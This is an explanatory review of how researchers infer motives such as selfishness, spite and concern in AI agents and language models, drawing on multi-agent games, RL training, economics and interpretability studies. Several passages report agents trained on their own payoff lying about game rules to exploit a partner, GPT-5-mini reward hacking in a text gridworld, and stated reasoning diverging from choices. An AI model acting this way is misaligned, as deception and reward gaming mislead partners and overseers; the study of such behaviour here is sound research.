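Here the prompt supplied the agents' entire motive. Zhou, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that individual agents are following instructions, and say they mainly want to know which characters survive in a population. The choice of victim is more interesting, because an instruction to care only about oneself doesn't specify whom to attack. Given the assigned character, the killings are better compared to tagging in Gathering, which benefits the tagger only by removing a competitor. An observer might take the killings for spite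 because fighting gives the attacker no health.

The same experiments offer a rare chance to check an observer's guesses about motive against a correct answer. GPT-5 read records of what the agents did and correctly identified each one's character about 89% of the time. This is much easier than judging an unfamiliar agent, since there were only four characters to choose from and the design pushed agents to act in character.

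### Egoists and altruists among 225 residents

Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, leave more of the choice to the model. Their 225 agents live in nine blocks with room for 50 each. A resident's reward depends on how full the block is. With ρ as the share of places taken, the reward is

2ρ if ρ is at most 0.5, and 1.5 − ρ if it is higher

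A half-full block gives the highest reward. If the residents spread out evenly, 25 to a block, each resident's reward is 1. A resident who moves changes the rewards of everyone in the old block and the new one, and so can gain at the others' expense.

The prompt describes a "SELF-reward" and a collective reward, which is the sum over all residents. The main version asks the model to consider both in its reasoning but gives no weights. The prompt therefore supplies two possible motives and lets the model decide how to balance them.

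Groups run by Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 reached the best possible total. Groups run by o1-mini and o3-mini settled at about 86% of it. Li and colleagues call the first kind "Altruistic Optimizers" and the second "Adaptive Egoists". They class more than half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and DeepSeek-R1's actions as altruistic, and none of o3-mini's.

Two logged decisions show how little some of these choices reveal about the weight on others.

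- An o1-mini agent calculated that moving would raise its own reward from 0.96 to 0.98 and lower the total from 210.40 to 208.96. It moved. By its own figures, the others would lose 1.46 between them, so the choice implies a weight on their combined reward below 0.02/1.46, or about 0.014.
- A DeepSeek-R1 agent calculated that moving would lower its own reward from 0.98 to 0.96 and raise the total by 1.40. It moved. The others would gain 1.42, so the choice implies a weight above 0.02/1.42, which is also about 0.014.

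A weight of 1.3% on the others would produce the first choice, and a weight of 1.5% would produce the second. The two models may differ by much more than that, but these decisions don't establish the gap that the words "egoist" and "altruist" suggest.

The o1-mini agent also miscalculated. A fall of 1.44 in the total fits only a move from a block of 24 residents to a block of 26. As the 27th resident, the agent would receive 1.5 − 27/50 = 0.96, the same as before. It had overlooked the effect of its own arrival. The move harmed others and gained the agent nothing, so it wasn't selfish behaviour, although the stated reason was selfish. Li and colleagues' category of egoistic actions includes harmful moves that, like this one, bring the mover no gain.

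They conclude that the two types hold up across different prompts, but this is doubtful for o1-mini. When the prompt also asked agents to think about how their actions would affect other people's decisions and to plan for the long term, o1-mini's total rose from 86% to 94% of the best possible, and the share of its actions classed as egoistic fell from 14.5% to zero. A message board where residents could post suggestions raised its total by about as much. The total for o3-mini stayed near 86% throughout. They report one figure for each condition and no measure of how much runs varied, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

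### Training on one's own payoff

Reinforcement learning can change the behaviour of language models, as it can that of small networks. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (November 2025), Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained several open models on three two-player games, using each model's own points as its reward. One game was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the moves renamed A and B to make it harder for the models to recognise. The prompts they reproduce told players to maximise their total points. That instruction was the same before and after training, so it can't explain the change in behaviour.

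In Trust-and-Split, the most informative of the games, two players divide ten coins. Each draws a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players each send one message and then request a number of coins. If the requests add up to more than ten, they receive coins in proportion to their requests.

Suppose Red has the losing hand and Blue asks for all ten coins. If Red asks for none, Blue gets coins worth 100. If Red also asks for ten, each gets five, worth 5 to Red and 50 to Blue. Asking for the coins therefore gains Red 5 and loses Blue 50, so considering that round alone, Red would ask only if it gave Blue's reward less than a tenth of the weight it gave its own. Since each player wins half the hands on average, they average 27.5 each per round if both always ask for everything, and 50 each if both leave the coins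 to whoever values them more.

Training agents on their own points led to greedy play in every game and every model family. In Trust-and-Split, the agents truthfully told each other which hand they held, and then each asked for all the coins.

Piche and colleagues describe this as training that overrides a cooperative starting point. That is accurate for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where all the models began with scores above the greedy level. In the other two games, only the Qwen models were briefly more cooperative. The Llama and Gemma models began with low scores and moved directly to greedy play.

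The researchers also trained agents on the sum of both players' points. These agents earned the maximum when playing each other, but greedy agents easily exploited them, much as in Coins. In 2026 there were also reports of agents giving up their own score to help peers, and a conjecture that training on a group reward had caused this.

A third method, Advantage Alignment, is a form of opponent shaping that is practical for large models. Agents trained with it cooperated with cooperators and mostly defected against defectors. In Trust-and-Split, six of eight training runs reached high joint rewards. New agents rewarded for their own points learned to cooperate when trained against the agents from these six runs, because greedy play no longer earned more points. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, an agent trained in the same way learned to exploit its partner, sometimes by lying about which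 hand beats which.

#### Does training on one game change answers elsewhere?

Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, trained a model to maximise its payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to defect. They then compared it with the original model on three tests that were not part of the training: a measure of social value orientation, a questionnaire about narcissism, and the Dictator Game, in which one player alone decides how to split a sum with another. The trained model's responses were consistently more selfish and individualistic.

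A model that had only learned to defect in one game would have answered the other tests as before. If it had learned a rule like "choose the option that pays me most", its answers would have changed in the Dictator Game and on social value orientation, where the options are payoffs. A narcissism questionnaire has no payoffs, so a change there would need a broader explanation. Jiao and colleagues suggest a shift in the model's underlying social preferences. Another possibility is that training changed the character the model writes as, which would affect its answers about itself more directly than what it does for others.

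The effects of narrow training don't always spread like this. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a forum post, describes a model that learned to exploit flaws in its reward but did so only where an easy exploit was available, and showed little sign of a general change in character. Effects that do spread can also be helpful. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios targeting beneficial traits improved behaviour on dozens of tests, including in areas outside the training.

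Some researchers choose a social preference first and then train the model towards it. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), the reward in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma includes a moral value for the action or its consequences, and training on it can make a model unlearn a selfish strategy. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* starts from a formula for a self-interested or a moral player, calculates the best action under that formula for each set of payoffs, and fine-tunes the model on those examples. As with gridworld agents trained on weighted objectives, the designers know what they trained for but still have to find out what the model learned.

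### Programs for Gathering, and boards with no rival

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write programs to play Gathering instead of playing it themselves. Each model gets its program's results and then revises the program three times. Ten agents run the same program, and the goal given in the prompt is the highest reward per agent. An agent's own reward and the group's reward therefore coincide on average, and a program cannot gain by exploiting the other agents, because they are copies of it.

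In one condition, the model received only the average reward. An example program from this condition gave each agent a strip of the board but also contained detailed rules for combat. Agents finished off rivals that had taken one hit, chased wounded ones and fled when about to be tagged. In the other condition, the model also received measures of equality, sustainability and peace. The example from that condition divided the board by walking distance and never fired the beam.

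The combat is more likely to have come from the prompt than from a selfish motive, since every agent the program removed was another copy of itself. The prompt described the beam as a way to remove "rivals" and listed ready-made functions with names such as "get_opponents" and "exploitative_action". McDermott worried that such names would mislead programmers, and the programmer here was a language model. The extra measures may have had a similar effect, because the definition of peace mentioned the absence of aggressive beaming.

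These are single examples from representative runs, so they don't show how often each kind of program appeared. The average harvests were nearly equal whether the model was given only the reward or the other measures too. With Gemini, the ten agents together collected 4.58 apples per step with the reward alone and 4.59 with the other measures added. With Claude, the figures were 3.47 and 3.53.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the 2017 AI Safety Gridworlds into text. These tasks show whether a model pursues the visible reward or the hidden score, but they have no second agent competing for a reward. The prompts gave only the board, the agent's identity and the available moves, without stating a goal. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini settled into stepping back and forth over one arrow tile, and continued after describing this pattern in its reasoning.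 Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed full laps.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen models on the visible reward, which widened the gap between the visible reward and the hidden score. They attribute this to the models' initial competence, which lets them find a rewarding habit early and stick to it before they find anything better. A similar process could lead a model to take contested rewards without changing how much it cares about others, since a model that learns early that taking them earns reward may never try leaving them.

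### Are stated reasons evidence of motive?

One agent in the Sugarscape-style trials gave written reasons for attacking another, a kind of record that no agent in Coins leaves. It noted that its energy was critically low, that the other agent had not replied to its message, and that attacking might be the only way to survive. It then told the other agent, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

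Such a record can rule out some explanations. The apology makes it hard to argue that the agent took the energy without representing the other agent's loss. In a second example from Masumori and Ikegami, the agent noted that the other had already attacked it, so retaliation is part of the explanation. A count of attacks would not show this.

But the experimenters' prompts influenced what the models wrote. Masumori and Ikegami's prompt asked agents to describe their "thoughts and feelings". Li and colleagues' prompt included an answer template with the words "I value [reason], therefore I choose [action]". The o1-mini agent took most of its wording from this template when it wrote that it valued its personal satisfaction and therefore chose to move. The reason it filled in is still informative, because DeepSeek-R1 filled the same gap with both personal and collective rewards.

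When the prompt assigns an agent a motive, the reasons the agent gives mostly repeat it. An agent told to play a selfish hunter-gatherer is following its instructions when it says it attacked to survive. In Mohammadi and Yavari's experiment, the program supplied the guilt, so an agent that mentions guilt before giving power away may only be repeating what it has just read.

The stated reasons may affect the moves, because in all these formats the model writes its reasoning first and produces its move from text that includes that reasoning. The o1-mini agent's mistake is consistent with this. With the correct figure instead of 0.98, an agent that cared about its own reward would have had no reason to move. But the model may already have been inclined to move and produced a figure to match.

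Messages to other players are weaker evidence. The agents that Piche and colleagues trained on their own points described their hands honestly while taking all the coins they could, and the agent trained against GPT-5 nano sometimes lied about the rules. In both cases, training rewarded messages, true or false, only for their effect on the score. The same concern applies to private reasoning if training rewards only the moves that follow it.

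Asking another model to interpret the reasons doesn't solve this problem. Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the agents' explanations into themes, and it found a "Collective-Centric Motivation" in the reasoning of agents that also ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. That theme summarizes how the agents described their choices, but it adds no independent evidence that the descriptions were true.

A model's stated reason is also behaviour, and different objectives could produce the same words, just as they could produce the same moves. It is most useful when it contains something the prompt did not invite. One of Çağatan and Zhao's tasks gives a high hidden score to an agent that doesn't resist interruption, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored close to the maximum. From its moves alone, it seemed to accept being interrupted, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object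 to collect. When the tile stopped it, it concluded that it must have picked the object up.

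## What kind of test could tell one motive from another?

An agent's moves, and any reasons it writes down for them, usually fit several motives. Researchers can narrow these down by changing the game so that different motives lead to different moves, or by looking inside the network that produces the moves. An easier option is to ask the people who play against the agent about its motives.

### Impressions after a minute of play

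In *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation*, 501 people played Coins with trained agents and rated them. The agents were trained with social value orientations of 0 or 45 degrees. Here the angle is a target for how the two players' rewards compare, so an agent at 45 degrees aims for an equal division. As in earlier Coins experiments, the 0-degree agents took coins of both colours, while the 45-degree agents learned, more slowly, to leave the other player's coins. The researchers then made a clumsy version of each agent by replacing about half its moves with random ones, which gave four agents in total.

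In the first two studies, 101 and 99 people played 12 one-minute games each, three with each agent. In the third, 301 people each played a single game with one agent. After every game, participants rated how "warm", "well-intentioned", "competent" and "intelligent" the agent was. In all three studies, they rated the 45-degree agents much warmer than the 0-degree agents, and the clumsy agents less competent than the steady ones. The published test statistics for the third study imply that the angle accounted for about a quarter of the variation in warmth ratings, and clumsiness for about a tenth of the variation in competence ratings.

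People formed these impressions from very little evidence. Each of the 121 squares had a 0.0005 chance of producing a coin at each step, so a game of 300 steps produced about 18 coins. If half were in the participant's colour, the participant saw the agent take or leave about nine of their coins.

So people can tell a 0-degree agent from a 45-degree one by playing with it. But the angle also changed how often an agent took their coins, and no two agents in the study took coins equally often for different reasons. An agent that left coins to avoid retaliation, or because it preferred its own colour, might have seemed just as warm. The ratings did reflect more than lost points, since warmth and competence ratings predicted which agents people preferred better than the players' own scores did. People may have noticed how an agent moved, such as whether it chased a coin or just crossed it, but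 this still doesn't test its motive.

Some participants read too much into their partner's behaviour. One felt "anger and hatred" towards a 0-degree agent and described it as "hateful and mean", and another said it was almost as if their partner was taunting them. Both described spite, but the 0-degree setting represents self-interest. Another participant admitted taking coins from a clumsy partner "because it was easy" and felt bad about it. An observer who scored only that person's moves would have recorded selfish behaviour, but the guilt suggests that the person cared at least somewhat about the partner's losses.

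### Running a plan in reverse

Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, built a model of how people might make such judgements. In their videos, a Large agent and a Small agent move around a maze that contains a flower and a tree. Small wants to reach one of the two objects. Large may also want an object, or it may have a social goal, which is to help or hinder Small. A Large with a social goal receives

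ρ × (Small's expected reward) − (cost of Large's own move)

A positive ρ makes Large helpful, and a negative ρ makes it a hinderer.

To judge Large from a video, the model works out how good each move would be under each candidate goal, and assumes that Large chooses better moves more often:

P(move | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the move under that goal)

β sets how reliably Large picks the best move. Bayes' rule then converts the probability of the moves under each goal into the probability of each goal given the moves.

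Twenty adults watched 24 scenarios, each at four lengths, and chose between four possible goals (flower, tree, help and hinder). For helping and hindering, the inverse-planning model's probabilities correlated with people's judgements at 0.86 and 0.81. An alternative model based on ten visual cues, such as the distance between the two agents, reached only 0.67 and 0.66, even though the researchers had fitted it to the same judgements. After the full videos, the goal people favoured was also the inverse-planning model's most probable goal in 23 of the 24 scenarios.

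In one scenario, Large walks over both objects, so at first its goal could be either one. Then it steps off the second object and blocks Small's path. Both the model and the participants strongly inferred hindering from that step, because a Large that wanted the object would have stayed on it. In another scenario, Large pushes Small one step towards the flower and then goes to the tree. People saw this as help, but the model did not infer helping, because Small was already so close to the flower that a helpful Large had no need to push it.

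The researchers designed the videos, so the agreement shows that the model captures how people judge motives, not that those judgements were right about any agent. The model considers only the goals on its list, so it would still place a Large agent that moved out of habit, or to avoid retaliation, under one of the four headings.

The same calculation shows which observations would be informative in Coins. Suppose that a greedy Red counts only its own points, while a spiteful Red counts only Blue's losses, gaining half a point for each point Blue loses. Both subtract half a point for the effort of stepping onto a coin. Considering only that step, taking a blue coin is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the greedy Red and, because Blue loses two points, 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the spiteful Red. Both take blue coins equally often, so even a hundred observations of Red taking one would not distinguish greed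 from spite.

Suppose blue coins give the collector no reward but still reduce Blue's by 2. Taking one is then worth −0.5 to a greedy Red and 0.5 to a spiteful Red. With β = 2, the value Ullman and colleagues use, the spiteful Red takes the coin 73% of the time and the greedy Red 27%. Each coin Red takes multiplies the odds that Red is spiteful rather than greedy by about 2.7, and five in a row multiply them by about 148.

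### Giving people the option to take

Economists had a similar problem with the Dictator Game, in which one player, the dictator, can share money with an anonymous stranger. Most dictators give some away, and many economists interpreted this as concern for the stranger. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) tested that interpretation by changing the dictator's options. In the basic version, both players received $5, and the dictator received another $5 to keep or share. In other versions, the dictator could also take money from the stranger.

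| Version | Dictators | Share who gave something | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

Everyone who gave money in the basic version could have given nothing. If they gave because they preferred the stranger to have the money, they should still prefer giving it to keeping it when taking is also an option. Different people played each version, but the groups presumably began with similar preferences.

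In the last version, both players first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour. The possible payoffs were the same as in the previous version, but two-thirds of dictators neither gave nor took, and only 13 of 47 took anything. A fixed weight on the stranger's payoff would not produce this difference, because it would apply equally to earned and unearned money.

*Dictator game giving* (Bardsley, 2008) also found that people's generosity could reverse when they were able to take, and concluded that giving in these games may be an artefact of the experiment, because participants respond to cues about what they are supposed to do. List suggests that different options invoke different social norms, so people feel free to give nothing when they could have taken money. Neither explanation implies that the dictators were purely selfish, and many did not make the most selfish choice even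 when they could take $5.

Coins has the opposite limitation, since Red can take Blue's coins or leave them alone but cannot give Blue anything. A designer could add green coins that are worth nothing to Red and 2 points to Blue. By collecting them, Red would be helping Blue, not just avoiding harm. If adding green coins also changed how often Red took blue coins, and not just because Red had less time for them, a fixed weight on Blue's reward could not fully explain Red's behavior.

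### Spite, retaliation and a collapsing table

Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello (2007) used a physical task to separate spite from retaliation in chimpanzees. A chimpanzee could pull a rope to collapse a table, dropping the food on it to the floor, out of everyone's reach. Pulling the rope never gained the chimpanzee any food.

Kenneally's *Simian crime and punishment* reports that chimpanzees pulled a rope that collapsed the food table about 30% of the time when they could see the food but not reach it, whether or not another chimpanzee was eating it. The rate rose to 50% after another chimpanzee had stolen the food by sliding the table away, according to Live Science's *The Bright Side of Spite Revealed*. Chimpanzees almost never collapsed the table while they were eating from it.

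Chimpanzees pulled the rope just as often when nobody was eating as when a partner was eating (30%), so frustration is a better explanation than spite. Without the condition in which nobody was eating, the pulling would have looked like spite. Frustration at unreachable food can't alone explain the rise after a theft, because the food was out of reach in the other conditions too. The rise therefore points to retaliation.

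In a Yale study, capuchin monkeys collapsed a partner's table even when the partner merely had more food, as Hathaway (2016) reports in *Monkeys express spite toward those who have more*. This may not be spite in the strict sense, because an inequity-averse monkey would also collapse the table of a partner that had more. To distinguish the two motives, the test would need a further condition in which the partner had less food. A spiteful monkey would still collapse the table then, but an inequity-averse one would not.

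### Controls for a gridworld

Similar controls are possible in Coins. The table below illustrates them with five invented versions of Red. Each version follows its objective perfectly and understands every rule that the condition doesn't hide.

- The indifferent Red counts only its own points and considers only the coin in front of it.
- The concerned Red also counts each point Blue gains or loses as 0.7 of a point.
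- The spiteful Red counts its own points and adds half a point for each point Blue loses.
- The strategic Red counts only its own points but looks ahead, and expects Blue's retaliation to cost it 10 points.
- The habit-driven Red collects red coins and walks past blue ones, whatever the payoffs.

In the ordinary game, taking a blue coin gives Red 1 point minus 0.1 for the step. It leaves Blue 3 points worse off, counting the coin Blue misses. Each entry shows what Red does with a coin that would make Blue lose points if Red took it, under the ordinary rules or, after the swap, under the new ones.

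| Condition | Indifferent | Concerned | Spiteful | Strategic | Habit-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | Takes | Leaves | Takes | Leaves | Leaves |
| Blue is absent | Takes | Takes | Takes | Takes | Leaves |
| Red does not know about the penalty | Takes | Takes | Takes | Leaves | Leaves |
| The coin is worth nothing to Red | Leaves | Leaves | Takes | Leaves | Leaves |
| Leaving the coin costs Red 2 points | Takes | Takes | Takes | Leaves | Leaves |
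| Blue cannot retaliate | Takes | Leaves | Takes | Takes | Leaves |
| Colours swapped, so red coins cost Blue points | Takes | Leaves | Takes | Leaves | Takes |

The indifferent and spiteful Reds differ only when the coin is worth nothing to them. *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness* (Kimbrough and Reiss, 2012) reports a similar test with people. Participants could repeatedly harm anonymous others at no cost to themselves, and the victims could not tell that anyone had harmed them on purpose. Most participants either did no harm or did as much as they could. With artificial agents, making harm completely free of penalty is a weakness in the design, because an indifferent agent has no reason to prefer either option and may do harm by accident. The small step penalty in the table breaks that tie.

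The indifferent and strategic Reds have the same selfish motive and differ only in how far ahead they look. Ruling out retaliation exposes the strategic one, but only if Red can tell that retaliation is impossible. For example, the designer might put the last coin of a game next to Red and display the number of steps left.

Revealing the penalty matters most for an agent that takes coins. If Red takes them while the penalty is hidden and stops when it learns of the penalty, it had acted from ignorance rather than indifference. Red might also have stopped for fear of retaliation, so this control works best when Blue cannot retaliate. A designer would have to display the penalty on the board, perhaps as a number on each coin, and train Red on boards where the number varies. With a language model, the experimenter can state the penalty in the prompt, but should try several wordings because framing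 can change what the model does.

Making it costly to leave a coin seems like a good test of concern, since an agent that pays to spare another must have some reason for it. In the table, however, the concerned Red gives in and takes the coin, while the strategic Red holds out because retaliation would cost it more. The control is more useful if the experimenter raises the cost gradually. If *c* is the cost at which Red starts taking, its weight on Blue's reward is

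*w* = (0.9 + *c*)/3

For the concerned Red, *c* is 1.2 and the formula correctly gives a weight of 0.7. The strategic Red holds out until *c* is 9.1, so the formula gives a weight of about 3.3, even though this Red doesn't count the other player's reward at all.

Three of the conditions are enough to identify all five Reds: a worthless coin, no retaliation and swapped colours. Real agents would be harder to sort because they make mistakes and may combine several motives. The experimenter would therefore need many coins per condition, and would have to check that Red could reach them.

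Training is a bigger problem. If researchers retrain Red in each condition, they learn what that training signal teaches, not why the original Red acted as it did. If they freeze Red's network and change a payoff it cannot observe, Red will behave as before whatever its motive. The test therefore needs an agent that can observe the payoffs on the board, and it must present them in combinations that did not appear in training.

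Even then, a network could pass the test with a more elaborate habit, such as leaving any coin marked with a large penalty whenever Blue is on the board. Each new condition means that a habit must be more complicated to match the predictions for concern. A habit that matched all of them would respond to Blue's presence, the size of Blue's loss and how much Red gives up, and some philosophers would say that little distinguished it from concern.

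### Looking inside the policy

Two agents that pass the same behavioural tests may still rely on different information. In *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen, Jaques and colleagues (2022) designed a method for telling whether agents are coordinating or have found some other way to exploit the reward function. Each agent's network must estimate a set of named concepts, including features of the other agents, before it chooses a move. Researchers can then overwrite an estimate and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports that such interventions show when a team has learned to coordinate, which features of the other agents its coordination depends on, and which agents are "lazy", meaning that they leave the work to their teammates.

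In Coins, a researcher could overwrite Red's estimate of Blue's position, or make Red's network register that Blue is absent. If Red kept leaving blue coins as before, its restraint would look more like a habit tied to coin colour. This inference holds only if all the information about Blue passes through the named concepts. If the network has another route from the board to the move, it can bypass the altered estimate and use the original information.

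The size of the effect can also mislead. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a method that lets a human expert correct an agent's concept estimates during play, and warns that small changes in one agent's performance can greatly change how a team coordinates. A large drop in the joint score after an intervention therefore doesn't mean the altered concept weighed heavily in the agent's decisions.

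Most trained agents have no named concepts built in, so researchers have to find the relevant representations after training. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did this for an agent that pushes boxes around a gridworld. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal state, to detect the agent's plan. They then used what the probes had learned to write a worse plan into the network, and the agent carried it out. The gridworld had no second agent, but the same technique could in principle alter what Red's network represents about Blue.

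A probe alone would not be enough. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) stresses that a network may contain information it never uses to choose its output. In games with several players, one altered move also changes everything that follows. The paper therefore removes a direction from the model's internal state and reruns the rest of the game, instead of measuring only the effect on the next move. In Coins, this would show whether Red provoked Blue by taking one extra coin, and how Red then responded.

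#### Features that make a model give

Zhang, Wang and colleagues come closer to intervening on a social motive in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026). They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, to divide 100 units of money in the Dictator Game. It gave away 46.4% with a neutral prompt, 49.1% when the prompt called it generous and 22.1% when the prompt called it selfish. The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into more interpretable features, to find the 2,048 features that differed most between the generous and selfish prompts.

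They then kept the generous prompt but gave some of these features the values they had under the selfish one. Altering 328 features that were more active in multi-step reasoning tasks reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the gap between the two prompts. Altering 328 features chosen at random from those that favoured neither type of task reduced it by only 0.6 points. The researchers also combined the differences into a single direction and pushed the model along it while it played other games under a neutral prompt. In the Trust Game, where money sent to a partner grows and the partner may return some, the model's average investment rose from 16.4% to 43.2% when pushed towards generosity and fell to 2.8% when pushed towards selfishness. The same pushes made almost no difference to three reasoning puzzles with numerical answers.

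These features clearly affect how much the model gives in more than one game, but it is less clear that they represent concern for the other player. A higher investment in the Trust Game may reflect generosity or confidence that the partner will return the money. The Ultimatum Game, in which a responder can reject an offer and leave both players with nothing, is more informative. A responder that cared more about the proposer should accept lower offers, but pushing the model towards generosity raised the lowest offer it would accept. This result fits a preference for equal splits better, and some of the features do promote words such as "split" and "equal".

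The researchers found the features by comparing a generous persona with a selfish one, so the features may partly reflect how the model plays an assigned character. Changing them could alter the model's behaviour in many games without showing which motive, if any, the model has when nobody assigns it one.

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) used a similar method with different results. Pushing a model along an "altruism" direction raised its average gift in the Dictator Game from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100. Pushing the other way did not reliably make the model more self-serving. The paper suggests that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions. If so, removing whatever produces generosity would not leave a selfish motive behind. With strong pushes, the model's stated reasoning sometimes stopped matching its final choice, so an intervention can also damage the process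 it is supposed to reveal.

#### What a positive result would license

Suppose researchers found a direction in Red's network that tracked how many points Blue was about to lose. A spiteful Red would need this information as much as a concerned one, so researchers could not tell them apart by finding the direction, but they could by removing it. A concerned Red would start taking blue coins, while a spiteful Red would stop taking the ones that were worth nothing to it.

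If Red did begin to take blue coins, the researchers could conclude that it had been leaving them because of something in its network that tracked Blue's loss. That would rule out a simple colour habit but not strategy, because in the ordinary game Blue's loss also predicts retaliation. They would have to repeat the removal in a game where Red knew that Blue could not retaliate. A strategic Red would already be taking the coins there, so the removal would make little difference. If Red took them only after the removal, the evidence that it cared about Blue would be much stronger, at least in the sense of giving Blue's reward positive weight.

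A failed intervention would be harder to interpret, because Red might ignore Blue's loss, or its network might hold the same information somewhere the researchers had not looked.
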